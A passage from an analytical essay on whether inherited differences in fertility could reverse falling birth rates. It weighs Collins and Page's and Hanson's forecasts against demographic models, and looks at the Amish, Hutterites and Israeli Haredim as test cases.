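In their simulations, fertility recovered quickly under some conditions. The simulations assumed a gene with two variants and a shock that halved average fertility from 3.6 to 1.8 without affecting women of the high-fertility type. If 40 per cent of women were of that type, fertility was back above replacement in the next generation. If only 1 per cent were, recovery took seven generations when the high-fertility variant was dominant (one copy was enough to have the effect) and 19 when it was recessive (two were needed). The result depends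 heavily on how many people were initially immune to the shock, which nobody knows.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the rise as a small bounce in the 2000s, after which fertility resumed its fall. Over the past twenty years the rate has fallen in all but ten of its member countries, and in 2024 only Israel was above replacement. World fertility has also fallen faster than expected. Collins and Page's median forecast for the end of the century was 2.21, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate for 2026 is already no higher than 2.19.

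Annual rates can mislead, but cohort fertility doesn't support the forecast either. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes Geruso and Spears's finding that in 24 countries in the Human Fertility Database, cohort fertility fell below 1.9 and no later cohort has returned to 2.1. Even Romania's ban on abortion, which came with severe limits on contraception, raised the annual rate only briefly and left completed family size unchanged. The Center for Retirement Research (2026) reports that recent cohorts are falling further behind earlier ones at the same ages, and the gap is so large that it finds catching up hard to imagine.

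This is strong evidence against an early recovery but weaker evidence against selection. Most of these countries have had low cohort fertility for only a generation or two. If selection added 0.2 children in that time while schooling, work and new norms subtracted 0.5, fertility would still have fallen. Collins and Richards cite a simulation of England and Wales in which even weak inheritance made the population of 2050 two and a half times as large as it would have been without it. On that view, births would be even lower today without selection.

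### How much inheritance has raised fertility

In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2020) directly estimated how much large families add to average fertility by being overrepresented. He used surveys from 40 developing countries in which women listed both their own children and their mothers' children. He then compared actual average fertility with what it would have been if every mother had contributed equally to the next generation.

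In populations with a total fertility rate below three, the difference averaged 4 per cent and reached 6 to 10 per cent in the most pronounced cases. In a country with a rate of 2.5, 4 per cent is about 0.1 children, a third of the 0.3 per generation in Collins and Page's model. Vogl also looked at the Dominican Republic, Kenya and Peru, where others had reported that fertility had stopped falling, and concluded that inheritance moderated the pace of change but was not its main cause.

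His estimate may be low for rich countries, where other research has found a closer link between the family sizes of parents and children. The link also grew stronger as the transition progressed. It was weak or even negative at first, because the most fertile families were the first to start having fewer children. Selection therefore helped fertility fall early in the transition and worked against the fall only later. Both findings support the direction of Collins and Page's forecast, though not its speed.

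### France and Rome as longer tests

France is the longest modern test of this forecast. Births there began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before they did in most of Europe, so selection has had some seven or eight generations to act. In Collins and Richards's simulation, fertility recovered within seven generations even when only 1 per cent of women started with the dominant high-fertility type. Yet fertility in France is still below replacement, as it is in every other OECD country except Israel.

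A defender of the forecast has two reasonable answers. First, France has had more births per woman than most of its neighbours for decades, as one would expect if selection began earlier there, though its generous support for families could also be the reason. Second, selection may have had little heritable variation to act on for much of those two centuries. If French women resembled Danish ones, genes had a considerable influence on fertility among those born in the 1880s, much less among those born over the next several decades, and a considerable influence again among those born after 1955.

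The same reasoning weakens Hanson's comparison with Rome. Studies of populations before the demographic transition find almost no relation between parents' fertility and their children's, which supports the reply that inherited desires mattered little before modern birth control. If Roman families were similar, Rome could have declined for centuries without any heritable differences in fertility for selection to act on. Hanson's other comparison, with the last few centuries of falling births, is harder to answer because fertility was substantially heritable for part of that time.

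The co-author who replied to Hanson on Overcoming Bias asked how culture could offset the cumulative effect of selection. One answer is that culture keeps changing, and Collins and Page concede that their forecast assumes no new shocks or lifestyles that lower births. They add that people in rich countries already have almost complete control over their fertility, and that women now work nearly as much as men. A further fall would therefore require a kind of change that the growing part of the population had not already withstood.

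Such changes seem to keep happening. Young Chinese women have rapidly lost interest in having children, which is hard to explain by contraception or work, since neither was new to them. The effect also accumulates only if selection favours the same genes in each generation. If the traits that led to large families in 1960 make little difference in 2020, selection has to start again with different traits.

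Other models allow for either outcome. In one by Kolk and colleagues, fertility recovers unless new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. Arenberg and colleagues argue that inheritance does not necessarily produce growth. In an abstract in New Economics Papers (2025), Galiani and Sosa expect high-fertility religious groups to bring about an upturn through upbringing, whereas Collins and Page base their forecast on genes.

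### Which traits would spread

Even if births recover, the trait that spreads may not be a desire for children. Collins and Page treat family size as the result of several traits, including a preference for children, conscientiousness, the ability to earn enough to attract a partner, and physical fertility. Their forecast uses only the heritability of family size, so it would be the same whichever of these traits was responsible.

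Kohler and colleagues propose that genes influence fertility mainly through people's motives for having children, because genetic influence is greatest where couples control their births. Collins and Page cite an American study in which the heritability of desired, ideal and expected family size ranged from 0.24 to 0.76.

The evidence for early births is at least as good. In *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility* (2001), Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues found a stronger genetic influence on the age at which Danish twins first tried for a baby than on how many children they had. Someone who starts at 22 has more time for a third child than someone who starts at 34, even if both want the same number. In a frontier population of French Canadians, the average age at first birth fell from 26 to 22 over 140 years, which Collins and Richards take as a sign of selection.

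The timing of births also complicates a Danish result that Collins and Page use to illustrate inheritance. Among people born in 1968–69, the 8.8 per cent with four or more siblings had 15.1 per cent of the cohort's children by the end of 1994. They were only about 26 then, so some of their lead must come from having children earlier, and it may have shrunk as others in the cohort had children in their thirties. Earlier births alone would not stop a population from declining. If each generation is smaller than the last, shorter generations make the population shrink faster.

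Less schooling is another route to larger families. In Bolivia, Vogl found no link between a woman's number of siblings and her own fertility among women born just after the Second World War. Among those born three decades later, each additional sibling was associated with 0.08 more children by age 25. Education accounted for more than half of that change. In the later group, women from large families got less schooling than other women, and women with less schooling had more children. If governments gave children from large families as much education as everyone else, much of this link would disappear even if genes and the desire for children stayed the same.

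Genes and schooling are hard to separate in rich countries too. Kohler and Rodgers cite a study in which education seemed to explain part of the link between IQ and age at first birth. Once the researchers allowed for genetic influences, education explained almost none of it. Some of the genes that affect when women have children may therefore also affect how well they do at school.

Genomic studies can avoid the assumptions behind twin research by comparing the DNA of unrelated people. In 2015, Tropf and colleagues used this method to confirm that common genetic variants affect fertility. In 2016, Barban and colleagues identified 12 places in the genome associated with reproductive behaviour, including age at first birth and number of children. Selection therefore has genetic variation to act on, but an association with family size does not show whether a variant works through the desire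 for children, schooling, or a habit of taking risks with contraception.

The genetic variants that affect fertility may also differ between countries. Tropf and colleagues later analysed 31,396 people from six countries and found that the effects of genes on fertility depended strongly on the environment. Collins and Page accept that different genes may be involved in different countries, but suggest that these could still act on the same underlying traits. If the genes differ between countries today, they may also differ between generations, which would slow any cumulative rise in fertility.

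Religiosity is perhaps the trait most likely to restore pro-natal values as well as birth rates. Collins and Richards cite a model by the economist Robert Rowthorn in which a genetic tendency to be religious spreads because religious people have more children. But this tendency raises fertility only where the available religions encourage large families and keep the children raised in the faith.

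## A model population in which the high-fertility group still shrinks

Children also learn from people outside the family, and two small mathematical models show how this can affect births. In the first, fertility falls and then recovers, unless people keep inventing new ways of life that go with small families. In the second, the high-fertility group shrinks even though its women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

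### A fall in births followed by a recovery

In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) treat the demographic transition as the spread of new lifestyles. In their simpler model, everyone takes on their parents' preference for a larger or smaller family, but can live by it only if at least one of their role models, a random group of people, already lives that way.

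The simulation starts with conditions like those of 200 years ago, according to a summary of the study in the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014). Families are large, but 80 per cent of people already prefer smaller ones (*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*). Most people with this preference can't act on it at first because they know nobody who lives that way.

An example shows why births then fall quickly. Suppose each person has five role models and 1 per cent of adults have small families. About 5 per cent of young people will have a role model with a small family, and four-fifths of those will want to follow the example, so nearly 4 per cent of the next generation will have small families. If family size made no difference to the mix of preferences, the share would rise to about 15 per cent in the following generation and 43 per cent in the one after.

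But once everyone can live as they prefer, differences in family size push births back up. If people who want small families have 1.5 children and the rest have three, the share who want large families grows each generation, from 20 per cent to 33, 50, 67 and 80. Average fertility rises from 1.8 to 2.7 in four generations. Kolk and colleagues ran their model for 25 generations and found the same pattern, a fall and then a lasting rise.

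The recovery is dependable in this model because nobody changes their mind about family size. Someone who wants a large family may lack a role model for it but still passes the preference on to every child.

### When new lifestyles keep appearing

In a more complicated version of the model, people had several preferences that affected family size. Some of these differed from their parents' preferences, and people could follow them without a role model. Births again fell and then rose, but they did not return to their starting level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that today's low fertility may persist if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

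One new lifestyle can't keep fertility low indefinitely, because the people it attracts have fewer children and so become a smaller share of the population. Each later lifestyle has to attract people whose families resisted the earlier ones. In the example above, selection raised average fertility from 1.8 to 2.25 in two generations. To cancel that, new lifestyles would have to lower fertility by 0.45 children per woman about every sixty years. Birth rates have fallen faster than that in many countries over the last sixty years, but nobody knows whether such lifestyles will keep appearing for centuries.

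In this simplified model, lifestyles are all-or-nothing and generations do not overlap. The Royal Society notes that it also omits limited resources, government institutions and the mass media. Leaving out the mass media probably matters most, since one television series can give millions of people the same role model at once. La Ferrara and colleagues found in 2012 that births fell in Brazilian communities after television shows about small families arrived.

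Kolk and colleagues also start from the observation that the link between parents' and children's family sizes is substantial and growing, but in France it has weakened. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that, after allowing for socioeconomic differences, the link among women born in the 1960s was only half as strong as it had been among women born in the late 1920s. The French result may not hold elsewhere, since most earlier studies of rich societies found a stable or growing link, though often with fewer cohorts or smaller samples. The weakening could help explain why French fertility has not recovered after two centuries of low births.

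### How small-family norms get into a group

Other models let peers (horizontal transmission) and teachers (oblique transmission) change the preference itself. Some children from a community with large families then grow up to have small families.

Parents can lead their children to prefer small families without wanting fewer grandchildren. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Ihara and Feldman in which parents are slightly inclined to pass on a liking for education. As average education rises, children learn more from teachers and less from their parents. A preference for small families then spreads along with schooling, faster than it could from parent to child alone.

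Kendal and colleagues found that a preference for contraception can spread even when natural selection strongly favours high fertility, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the large-family norm. Borenstein and colleagues then divided the population into groups that have contact with one another. Low-fertility preferences reached the less educated groups at a level of schooling that would have been too low if those groups had been isolated. The review suggests that these preferences spread most easily between groups that share a language, ethnicity or religion.

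The same research also supports the expectation of a recovery. In Fogarty and colleagues' model, new norms do not bring births down where people learn little from their peers. A community could therefore keep its large families by limiting its children's schooling and their contact with outsiders. Hanson expects the winning groups to be insular in this way.

### A group that has enough daughters but loses too many

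Arenberg and colleagues ask what share of children must leave the high-fertility group, however that happens, to stop a population from growing. They count only women and divide them into two types. High-fertility women average more than one daughter each, and low-fertility women average fewer than one. Each daughter either keeps her mother's type or switches to the other, with fixed probabilities.

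In their example, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, of whom 80 per cent keep the high-fertility pattern. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, of whom 75 per cent keep the low-fertility pattern. The other 25 per cent join the high-fertility group, so the example assumes that large families are attractive to outsiders. Multiplying these figures gives the transition matrix, which lists how many daughters of each type an average woman contributes to the next generation:

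| | Per high-fertility woman | Per low-fertility woman |
|---|---|---|
| High-fertility daughters | 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.0825 |
| Low-fertility daughters | 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.2475 |

A model population starts with 1,000 high-fertility women and 325 low-fertility women. The high-fertility women have 1,200 daughters, but 240 of them have small families. The low-fertility women have 107 daughters, of whom 27 join the high-fertility group. The next generation therefore has 987 high-fertility women and 320 low-fertility women, and both groups have shrunk by just over 1 per cent.

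The proportions hardly change in later generations. Whatever mix a population starts with, it settles into these proportions and then multiplies by the same factor each generation. That factor, the leading eigenvalue of the matrix, is about 0.987 here, so the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation and eventually disappears, even though three-quarters of the women belong to the high-fertility group.

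A survey of this population would nevertheless find that fertility runs in families. Daughters of high-fertility women average 1.03 daughters of their own, compared with 0.55 for daughters of low-fertility women. But a correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility does not show that the population will grow, even when one group is above replacement. Arenberg and colleagues consider the assumption that it does to be the main error in the research they criticise.

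If nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside, the calculation reduces to the earlier rule for a group without converts. It shrinks when

retention × daughters per high-fertility woman < 1

If no outsiders join, a group with 1.2 daughters per woman must keep more than 83.3 per cent of them to grow. When outsiders join at the rate in the example, the threshold falls to about 81.3 per cent, according to a formula in Arenberg and colleagues' appendix. That is only slightly above the example's retention rate of 80 per cent. Raising retention to 85 per cent raises the eigenvalue to about 1.039, and the population then doubles in roughly 550 years instead of halving in around 1,500.

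The result also depends on how few children the low-fertility women have. An average of 0.33 daughters means about two-thirds of a child per woman, which is below even the rates in Thailand and Singapore. If they had 0.7 daughters and everything else stayed the same, enough of their daughters would join the high-fertility group for the population to grow by 4 per cent per generation. But the example also assumes that a quarter of the children from small families choose to have large ones, which is unlikely. If only 5 per cent did, the population would shrink again, about as fast as in the original example.

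The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether children keep their parents' preference. In Kolk and colleagues' simpler model, they always do, so the high-fertility type takes over. In the two-type model, a fifth of the high-fertility type's daughters leave it in every generation, which keeps births low even without new lifestyles. Arenberg and colleagues found that the population could still decline when the chance of switching depends on how common each type is, including in a version with two sexes and matching between partners. These versions allow for the possibility that fewer daughters leave as small families become rarer and there are fewer people to copy.

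### Whether large families stay large

All of this assumes that the high-fertility group keeps having the same number of children. Arenberg and colleagues checked this with the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover mainly developing countries. They compared how many children women born in 1950–54 and women born in 1985–89 had by age 30, in 48 countries with nearly 45 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its births. The number fell in all but two.

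They then divided Indian women into 16 groups by whether they lived in the north or south, lived in a city or the countryside, were Muslim, and had any education. Births by age 30 fell in every group, including those that started with the most children.

If women are having children later, counting their children at age 30 could make it look as if they are having fewer. Arenberg and colleagues reply that the decline also appears when they count at older ages, although they can do this only for the earlier cohorts. Postponement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but it may explain some of it among the younger women.

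Falling fertility makes the retention condition much harder to meet. Geruso and Spears, quoted in *Perpetually Declining Population?*, write that high fertility used to mean six children per woman and now means 2.5. If half of all children are girls and all of them survive, a group with six children per woman can lose almost two-thirds of its daughters and still grow. A group with 2.5 must keep more than 80 per cent of its daughters to grow, and a group with fewer than two shrinks even if nobody leaves. In Kolk and colleagues' model, too, the type that takes over can have below-replacement fertility.

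The surveys are good evidence about large populations but much weaker evidence about the small, closed communities Hanson has in mind. Each of the 16 Indian groups contains millions of women, so a sect of a few hundred thousand people would barely affect any group's average.

Genetic selection could also be at work within each of these groups, hidden by larger changes, as *Perpetually Declining Population?* argues. The surveys neither rule this out nor provide evidence for it. Even if it is happening, selection does not stop a population from shrinking while other causes outweigh it.

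### If the tendency to stay is inherited

People who expect fertility to recover can answer that retention will rise above 80 per cent because selection acts on it too. Families whose children more often leave the group will have fewer descendants in it.

Suppose a group averages 1.2 daughters per woman, and half its families keep 90 per cent of their daughters in the group while the other half keep 70 per cent. Average retention is 80 per cent, so the group shrinks at first. But if the daughters who stay keep their own daughters at the same rate as their mothers did, the first kind of family grows by 8 per cent per generation and the second shrinks by 16 per cent. The group is smallest after three generations, at about 93 per cent of its original size, and has fully recovered by the seventh.

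This argument works only if families differ in how well they keep their children in the group and pass that difference on, which has to be tested in real communities such as the Amish. Arenberg and colleagues also point out that rising retention does not help if fertility falls at the same time. A group that goes from keeping 80 per cent of 1.2 daughters per woman to keeping 95 per cent of 1.0 ends up with slightly fewer, 0.95 instead of 0.96.

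The defenders also answer that one successful group is enough, however small it starts. Imagine a million women, of whom 1,000 belong to a group that averages 2.5 daughters and keeps 80 per cent of them, so it doubles every generation. Everyone else, including those who leave the group, averages 0.8 daughters. The total population falls to about 350,000 after six generations but exceeds 1.5 million by the tenth.

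Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, develop this argument in a model where parents choose how many children to have and put effort into passing on their culture. Using American and global data, they find that groups with high fertility and high retention increase their share until the whole population grows. But the result depends on how they divide people up. The simulated American population shrinks when they group people by race and grows when they group them by religion.

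Part of the reason is that they use total fertility rates from 2023 for race but cohort fertility for religion. The women in the cohort figures had most of their children years earlier, when fertility was higher. Those figures can overstate how many children the next generation will have, especially if religious families are also getting smaller, as they are among churchgoing Americans.

### What each side must show

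Arenberg and colleagues set out to refute the claim that inheritance guarantees growth, which requires only one counterexample. They accept that a group with high fertility and low enough losses may yet appear. To establish that the world's population will keep shrinking, critics would have to show that every group, including the small and closed ones, will eventually have too few children or lose too many of them.

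Defenders need only one exception, but a community's present growth is not enough to show that it is one. In the example with a million women, the group had to keep its advantage for about ten generations, or 300 years, to grow from one woman in a thousand to a majority. Defenders would need evidence that a real community's cohort fertility is holding steady, that most of the children who stay have large families, and that both remain true as the community becomes too large to live apart from everyone else.

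## The Amish and the Hutterites

The Amish of North America come closer than any other community to the exception that the argument for a fertility recovery requires. They are of German descent, travel by horse and buggy and restrict modern technology. They numbered only a few thousand at the start of the twentieth century. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), compiled by its Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies, estimates that there were 421,200 in June 2026, counting children, and that the number doubles about every 20 years. They founded 43 settlements in the previous year, and no existing settlement dissolved.

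Growth may have slowed a little. By the Young Center's estimates, the Amish population has grown 32 per cent since 2017, a rate that would double it in about 22 years. It grew 2.5 per cent in the latest year, which would double it in 28 years, though a single year's estimate could easily be off.

### Six children, most of whom stay

American surveys rarely ask people whether they are Amish, so Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, looked instead for speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish communities, in a large yearly census survey. They compared the results with 71 directories printed by Amish communities, which cover roughly 90 per cent of the Amish population. Both sources gave a total fertility rate of just over six children per woman, about four times the American average. Earlier research had found about six children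 per woman among Amish women born in the 1950s, so cohort fertility also seems to have been high for a long time.

In an interview with Penn State, Anderson said that about 85 per cent of people born Amish stay, and that the share leaving seems to have fallen in recent years. Retention this high, with an average of 6.1 children per woman, is enough to explain the growth. About three of those children are daughters, of whom about 2.6 stay. If mothers are 28 on average when their children are born, the population doubles in just over 20 years. At 85 per cent retention, it would keep growing until fertility fell to about 2.5 children per woman.

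Converts add almost nothing to the Amish population. Anderson and Thiehoff found only 154 in nearly a century, many of whom later left, according to Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century*.

Amish children do not seem to inherit a particular family size from their parents. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites a study of Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879. The number of children they had was only weakly correlated with the wife's number of siblings (0.09) and the husband's (0.07). Large families were a norm of the whole community, whichever Amish family a person grew up in. Parents therefore have to keep their children in the community to pass on this norm, since children who leave also give it up.

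### How the Amish keep their children

Amish children grow up speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, and their schooling normally ends at about 14, after eighth grade. Their communities reject higher education, car ownership and the Internet. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, thinks the limits on technology share the purpose of reducing contact with outsiders, whether through using a device or through the training needed to maintain it. Language also seems to be a barrier to joining, since 24 of the 154 converts joined a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English.

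Nobody is born a member. Young people decide in late adolescence or early adulthood whether to accept baptism. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) explain that those who decline see less of their family and community and get less help from them. Those who accept and leave later face excommunication and shunning, which often isolates them completely.

In the Geauga settlement in Ohio, Greksa and Korbin found that the share of children who left the Amish fell even as men gave up farming and took jobs among outsiders. Many observers had expected such jobs to weaken this system. The share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 per cent in 1973 to 17 per cent in 1993, and most of the others worked in factories, lumber yards or construction. About 30 per cent of the children born there between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, compared with 5 per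 cent of those born between 1958 and 1967. The younger group were still only 25 to 35, but most people who leave do so before that age. In a settlement in Indiana, the share who left fell similarly, from about 18 to 5 per cent.

The father's job made less difference than expected. About 15 per cent of farming families had at least one child who left the community, compared with 13 per cent where the father worked in a factory or lumber yard and 12 per cent where he worked in construction. But the figure was 42 per cent for men with less common occupations. Greksa and Korbin suggest that some of these men may already have been less inclined to conform. An earlier study of the Lancaster settlement in Pennsylvania had found that children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave as children of farmers. A father's move out of farming therefore does not necessarily make his children more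 likely to leave the community, though it may have done so in some places.

Greksa and Korbin suggest that retention rose partly because American life changed much faster than Amish life, which made the difference between them clearer. Young people who worked among outsiders could judge that difference for themselves. Wage work also allowed more families to stay near their relatives, since a farmer needs 40 to 60 acres and a wage labourer needs only two to four acres for the horses.

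### The boiling-off hypothesis

Weight and Harpending (2016), in *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science*, propose a genetic explanation for the rise in retention. They suppose that people differ in a partly heritable liking for the plain life, which they call the "Amish Quotient". Young people with the lowest scores leave, and almost nobody joins. The average score among those who remain rises, so fewer people in the next generation want to leave. Weight and Harpending call this loss of the least committed "boiling-off".

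There is little direct evidence. Weight and Harpending use a study published in 1970, in which another researcher gave a personality questionnaire to 25 Amish and 25 non-Amish young men from one Indiana county. The two groups answered differently, but men with such different upbringings probably would, whatever their genes. A better test would compare people who stayed Amish with siblings who left, and check whether the stayers' children are also more likely to stay.

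Greksa and Korbin found that leaving runs in families. At least one younger child left in 60 per cent of families where the firstborn had left, compared with 15 per cent where the firstborn had stayed. Boiling off requires this pattern, but the pattern has other possible causes. An older sibling who has left can show the younger ones how to live outside, and some parents may be worse at passing on Amish values. Research on the Indiana settlement did not find that leaving was concentrated in particular families.

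The fall in leaving was also too fast for boiling off to explain all of it. The breeder's equation gives a rough limit. Suppose the 30 per cent of a generation with the lowest scores on the trait leave. Those who stay then average about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the whole generation. With a heritability of 0.3, their children keep only 0.3 of that gain, and the share who leave falls from 30 to 25 per cent. Even if children inherited the trait perfectly, more than 10 per cent would still leave. In Geauga the share fell to 5 per cent in thirty years, or about one generation.

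If boiling off happens, it favours people who are comfortable with Amish life and its rules, and does not directly select for wanting children. If their church came to approve of small families, these people would probably have them.

### Reaching eight billion

Growth from 400,000 people to eight billion is a 20,000-fold increase, which takes about 14.3 doublings. At 20 years each, the Amish would reach the present population of the world in 286 years. Modest changes in the rate of growth move the date a long way:

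| Doubling time | Basis | Years to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | The usual estimate | 286 |
| 23 years | Growth in Geauga, 1993–2014 | About 330 |
| 28 years | Growth in the year to June 2026 | About 400 |
| 37 years | Four children per woman, 85 per cent staying | About 530 |

All these dates fall within the centuries Hanson has in mind, so slower growth alone would not prove his forecast wrong. Slower growth would, however, give the other conditions more time to change.

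Land is the most obvious constraint. Amish households average a little over five people, so eight billion Amish would form about 1.5 billion households. At 40 acres each, their farms would cover about 60 billion acres, far more than the Earth's land surface of about 37 billion. If they all did wage work instead, pasture for their horses would take three to six billion acres, roughly as much land as the world now uses for crops. A reader of Overcoming Bias argues more generally that rural communities do not scale, so the Amish would have to have fewer children or move to cities, where they would meet mainstream culture.

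So far, leaving farming has lowered Amish fertility only modestly. *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, by the journalist Ellie Gardey Holmes, gives a rate of 5.9 children per woman for families outside agriculture and 6.88 for farming families, though without a source for either number. Even at 5.9, the population would grow very quickly. But today's Amish wage earners have a large outside economy to work for and sell to. If the Amish became the majority, they could not all make a living this way.

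Lyman Stone notes in *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) that Amish businesses sell to other Americans, so a change in their earnings could raise or lower Amish birth rates.

The Amish also need the majority to tolerate them. Their children can leave school at 14 partly because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send them to high school. As pacifists, they rely on other people to defend the country. They also use modern medicine and have a life expectancy of 81, but eight years of schooling is not enough to become a doctor. An Amish majority would have to train its own doctors or accept more deaths.

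Finally, the extrapolation assumes that fertility stays constant. *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement* reports that Geauga's total fertility rate fell consistently between 1924 and 2014, although women who had finished having children still averaged 6.9 births within marriage. Stone and colleagues find little or no decline nationally. They do find modest signs that couples in less strict churches limit their births, but none among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who live on farms without phones. At that group's birth rates, a woman who stayed married throughout her childbearing years would have about 11 children. Even if births fall in the less strict churches, the strictest ones could therefore keep the total Amish population growing, provided their children stay.

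### Why Hutterite families shrank

In 1950, the Hutterites would have seemed more likely than the Amish to keep growing rapidly. They too are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise adults rather than infants, but they own property in common and live in colonies of roughly 75 to 150 people. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s averaged around ten children. The Hutterites opposed birth control so strictly that demographers used them as the standard example of fertility without deliberate limits. As late as the 1970s, 98 per cent of their children stayed.

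Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that Hutterite women had more than 10 births each until the middle of the twentieth century, but 4.8 by 1990. A count based on a 2024 directory found 58,392 Hutterites in 544 colonies. The number of colonies had risen by only 12.6 per cent in fifteen years, while the Amish population grew by 32 per cent in nine years.

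Growth that slow suggests the decline continued after 1990. If Hutterite women still had 4.8 children each and 85 per cent of those children stayed, the population should have grown by more than 40 per cent in fifteen years. Estimates based on typical colony sizes suggest it grew by between about 5 and 24 per cent. Steven Nolt, the director of the Young Center, says that retention is lower than it was in the 1970s but similar to that of other Anabaptist groups who live plainly. If he is right, smaller families must account for most of the slowdown.

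The Hutterites have kept their separate way of life. South Dakota News Watch reported in 2026 that they still speak their own German dialect and leave school after eighth grade. But their colony schools hire teachers from the local school district, which gives outsiders some influence over the children.

Rod Janzen and Max Stanton, in a 2010 book on the Hutterites, mention later marriage and more people leaving as causes of the fall. Sato et al. (1994), in *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, tested the role of marriage by tracing women in one of the three main branches through a church book. The steep fall began with women born in 1931–35, and later marriage could not explain it. The main change was that married women had fewer births after the age of 30. This would be expected if couples had begun to stop once they had as many children as they wanted, but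 Sato et al. leave the cause open.

Nolt suggests that housing may affect family size. Hutterite colonies follow a fairly standard building plan with limited space, whereas an Amish family can add a room. Smaller families also let a colony postpone the expense of splitting. When a colony nears 150 people, it has to buy land and put up buildings for a new one, and about half its members move there.

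A biological cause can explain only a little of the decline. *Inbreeding effects on fertility in humans* reports that the most inbred Hutterite women took longer to conceive, which could contribute to it. But among women born after 1920, the most inbred had families as large as the others'. Inbreeding in a population also cannot rise fast enough to halve its births within a generation or two.

The Hutterites show that a community can keep its language, its faith and most of its children while losing much of its fertility. High retention means that few people abandon a norm by leaving the group, but it does not stop the members from changing the norm together. The Hutterites still appear to have enough children to grow, so they do not refute the forecast that selection will restore pro-natal values, but they show how quickly a group's exceptional fertility can fall.

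### Insularity and the groups that might take over

Hanson thinks most discussions of low fertility leave out insularity. He argues that activists look for factors that would raise births but seldom notice how hard it is for any group to break from the norms of an increasingly uniform world culture. He therefore expects selection to favour communities that have large families and are isolated enough to keep having them.

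Differences among the Amish offer some support for the view that selection will restore pro-natal values. In *Amish Population Pyramids*, Colyer, Stein and colleagues compared the ages of people in three kinds of church around Holmes County, Ohio. The strict Andy Weaver churches and the Old Order churches had many children and few old people, as fast-growing populations do. The more open New Order churches had the age pattern of a population that is not growing. Smaller families, more young people leaving, or both could explain this. Whatever the cause, the stricter churches' share of the Amish is growing.

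The long economic decline that Hanson forecasts would make such groups more competitive. Today a community that refuses new technology falls further behind its neighbours every decade. Hanson argues that innovation would almost stop as populations and markets shrank, so refusing new technology would be only a small disadvantage. He compares the result to the growth of Christianity, whose followers, he says, outbred the rest of a declining Roman Empire. He allows that human-level AI or an end to ageing could prevent this. He thinks the majority could also prevent it by forcing these communities to adopt its customs while they are still small, but that doing so would raise the risk of human extinction.

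In a post on Overcoming Bias, he says he is "horrified" by the choice between trying to change world culture and joining a fanatical community that might outlast it. He expects the successors to discard many present-day values and inventions, and it worries him that they will probably be religious. He compares them to the medieval monks who decided which Roman manuscripts to copy. He advises working out which parts of modern knowledge such people would value by their own standards, and making those parts simple and cheap enough to use in a small community. He thinks that trying to slip in democracy or self-expression as well would only make them suspicious.

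Hanson has also suggested that the dominant culture could encourage new communities that keep most of its values but have their own customs of marriage and child-rearing. He gave polyamory and home schooling as examples of existing subcultures that differ in this way. One reader objected that he offered no evidence that polyamory raises fertility. Hanson doubts that the dominant culture would tolerate enough variety for the plan to work.

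Hanson's worry about values assumes that the successors would still resemble today's Amish when they became a majority. The Amish have already changed to keep growing. Factory work was once grounds for excommunication, but by 1993 it was the most common kind of job in Geauga. A people that grew 20,000-fold would have to accept many larger changes, including cities and probably longer schooling. Any of these could alter the size of their families or the values he expects them to impose.

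## Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel

The Amish would eventually have to move into cities if they kept growing. Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, already live in cities in a rich economy, and their parties have often decided who governs. Haredim follow their rabbis' rulings, keep apart from other Israelis and regard full-time religious study as the best life for a man. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million Haredim, 14.3 per cent of the population, up from 750,000 in 2009. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, use an algorithm to identify Haredim from government records and get a lower figure, 1.31 million or 12.9 per cent.

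The Haredi share is higher among children. Ultra-Orthodox schools have 27 per cent of the pupils in Hebrew-language education, according to Cahaner and Malach. In 2026 they took in 44,700 first-graders, compared with 63,000 in secular state schools, according to IsraelInfo's *Апокалипсис в образовании наступит досрочно*. The sociologist Eli Morgenstern projects that the two intakes will be equal by 2030. The projection assumes that secular schools keep losing pupils, a loss that demographers link to emigration.

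### Fertility rose before it fell

The large Haredi family is fairly new. According to Regev and Miletzky, the total fertility rate of Haredi women rose from 4.8 in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 by 2020 and was still at that level in 2023. In the Litvak (Lithuanian) stream, which puts the most emphasis on study, the rate doubled from 3.7 in 1955 to 7.4 in 2000. Manski and Mayshar call this rise a "reverse fertility transition" in *Private and Social Incentives for Fertility*.

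Selection could not have doubled births in 45 years. In Collins and Page's model, for comparison, selection adds 0.3 children per generation. Regev and Miletzky attribute the rise to a new ideal, the "society of learners", in which men study while their wives raise many children and often earn the family's income. A community can therefore restore pro-natal values by persuading its own members, before the descendants of large families outnumber everyone else, and those values can presumably weaken just as fast.

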